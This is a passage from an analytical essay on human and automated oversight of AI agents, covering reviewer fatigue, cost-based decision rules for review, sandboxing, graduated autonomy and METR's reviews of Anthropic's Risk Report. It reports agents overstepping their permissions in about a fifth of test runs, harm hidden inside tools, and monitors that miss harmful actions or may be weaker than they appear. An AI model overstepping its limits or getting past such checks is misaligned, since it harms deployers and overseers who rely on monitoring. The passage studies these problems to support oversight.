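The case for careful review depends on reviewers staying attentive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. Users must do their own work while judging commands, plans and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They tire of approving prompts, tend to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong, and over time lose the skill they would need to step in. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more by itself.

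Mitchell and colleagues add that careless oversight could lead to more bad actions, because developers train models on human feedback. If people approve bad actions without reading them, a model trained on those approvals may learn that the actions were fine.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about fatigue, but it happened within single sessions, so it isn't evidence that people lose their skills over months or years. Some evidence suggests that people still pay attention to the right kind of question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people also have more reason to read a single plan than the hundredth command of the day. The maintainer who turned away AISI's agent was also reviewing a single proposal.

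The rules differ greatly in how much reviewers' accuracy can fall, for example through fatigue, before human review stops being worthwhile. In the $100,000 case, human review is better than the check under the worst-case rule until reviewers miss 80% of harmful actions. Under the expected-value rule, with p at 0.2% and a check that misses 17%, human review is better only if reviewers miss fewer than 12%. If their miss rate rises from 10% to 13%, a deployer following the expected-value rule should stop paying for them or find a way to make them more careful again.

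Fatigue also changes the earlier result that a deployer who knew p would review either everything or nothing, which assumed a fixed miss rate. Suppose H is $10,000, p is 0.2% and there is no automatic check. Early in a session, a $2 approval catches 17% of harmful actions and prevents $3.40 of expected harm. After 50 prompts, it catches 5% and prevents only $1. The deployer should therefore ask for approval at first and then stop, even though it knows the error rate exactly. It would do better still to save the prompts for the most dangerous actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and deliberately slowing them down at important moments.

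### Sorting actions by what they could cost

Deployers already sort actions to some extent. In auto mode, Claude can read files freely and edit files inside the project, because version control keeps the old copies. Most other actions go to the check. Anthropic designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, have banned the most dangerous commands. One of them also goes back to manual review whenever Claude's work will reach another team.

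A more ambitious proposal is to use a different decision rule for each class of action, such as expected value for cheap, reversible actions and the worst case for severe, irreversible ones. We can see where this would matter by keeping the same check and careful review and changing only H:

| Average harm, H | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $6 | No review under all three rules |
| $6 to $530 | No review or the check, depending on the rule |
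| $530 to $1,400 | The check under all three rules |
| $1,400 to $2 million | The check or careful review, depending on the rule |
| Above $2 million | Careful review under all three rules |

Once actions are sorted by stakes, all the rules give the same choice for some classes. But they can disagree when the stakes are between $1,400 and $2 million, and many of the actions that worry deployers will fall in that range. The worst-case rule switches to careful review at $1,400, while the expected-value rule, with p at 0.2% and a check that misses 17%, switches at about $71,000.

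One argument for changing rules between classes is that deployers know less about severe actions. An agent edits files thousands of times a week, so its deployer can estimate the error rate well. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, so there is less evidence for a prior. The drawback is that the treatment of an action changes abruptly at an arbitrary line. If the deployer switches to the worst-case rule at $10,000, an action just above that line gets a $10 review that prevents about $1.40 of expected harm, while one just below it gets only the check. A cap on the probability of severe harm would protect against disaster without this abrupt change in how the deployer values harm.

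It is better to sort actions for review by the damage that would remain after any repair than by reversibility alone. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, but most such emails do little damage. A company that restores a deleted database from a backup may still lose a day's business. Reversibility has a separate value when the deployer expects to learn something soon, as in the example of deleting old records.

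It can also be hard to tell which class an action belongs to. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history, because a file in that project defines the clearing step differently. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

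The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox after saving a copy of the current state. It then shows an automatic reviewer what the command changed, and keeps the result or restores the copy. On one set of tasks, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks.

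This is better than guessing the class from the command's wording. For actions that stay on one machine, it also makes some otherwise irreversible harm reversible. It can't take back a message that has left the machine, so Caper disables network access while the command runs. Payments, emails and changes to live services still need another kind of review.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that agents are more careful when more is at stake. They tested 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would do direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. So a deployer shouldn't assume a lower p for its most dangerous class without evidence from that class.

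A deployer can also adjust the check for each class of action. The first stage of Anthropic's check, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. At p = 0.2% and H = $100,000, the lower miss rate saves about $21 per action, so using the first stage alone is worthwhile if a false alarm costs less than about $257. At H = $1,000, that threshold falls to about $2.57. This stricter setting therefore makes sense for dangerous actions but would mostly be a nuisance for routine ones.

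### Earned autonomy and capability thresholds

After an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on research priorities. A companion document on agents recommends graduated autonomy, in which people approve actions at points chosen by risk and reversibility, and the requirements relax as an agent proves reliable. Utah's prescription pilot has the same structure. The document also acknowledges that people can't approve every step and that frequent prompts make them careless.

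Careless reviewers make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent's true error rate is 1% and reviewers miss 86.4% of harmful actions, they will record an error rate of only 0.136%. As they tire and their catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the recorded rate drops from 0.17% to 0.05%. The agent then appears more than three times as safe, although it hasn't changed. Before relaxing the requirements, a deployer should test its reviewers with planted actions or have someone carefully audit a random sample.

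Developers face a similar decision about whole models. Some of their policies call for stronger safeguards once they can't rule out a dangerous capability, even if nobody has shown that the model has it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 on this basis. Like the upper-bound rule, such a policy puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. It is less restrictive than the worst-case rule might suggest, because the developer can still release the model with better security. But as models improve, dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out, and a developer will be tempted to accept weaker evidence of safety.

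Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues mainly in terms of expected harm. It concludes that the expected harm from known misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is low. It also claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and it treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic made its misalignment argument more formally than its arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons.

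METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These judgments are consistent because the first is about the most likely level of risk, which matters most under the expected-value rule, while the second is about how high the risk could be, which matters most under the upper-bound rule. Someone asking METR whether Anthropic's models were safe enough would therefore need to specify the standard.

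METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. This is a good argument about the models of July 2026, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. A better agent may have a lower p on ordinary work and a much larger H when something goes wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is the problem of a fault that tests can't reveal. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider would probably underestimate m. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing.

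A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was similarly divided when it came out in November. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. If a threshold applies whenever a developer can't rule out having crossed it, then by METR's assessment the early warning threshold would already have applied in July.
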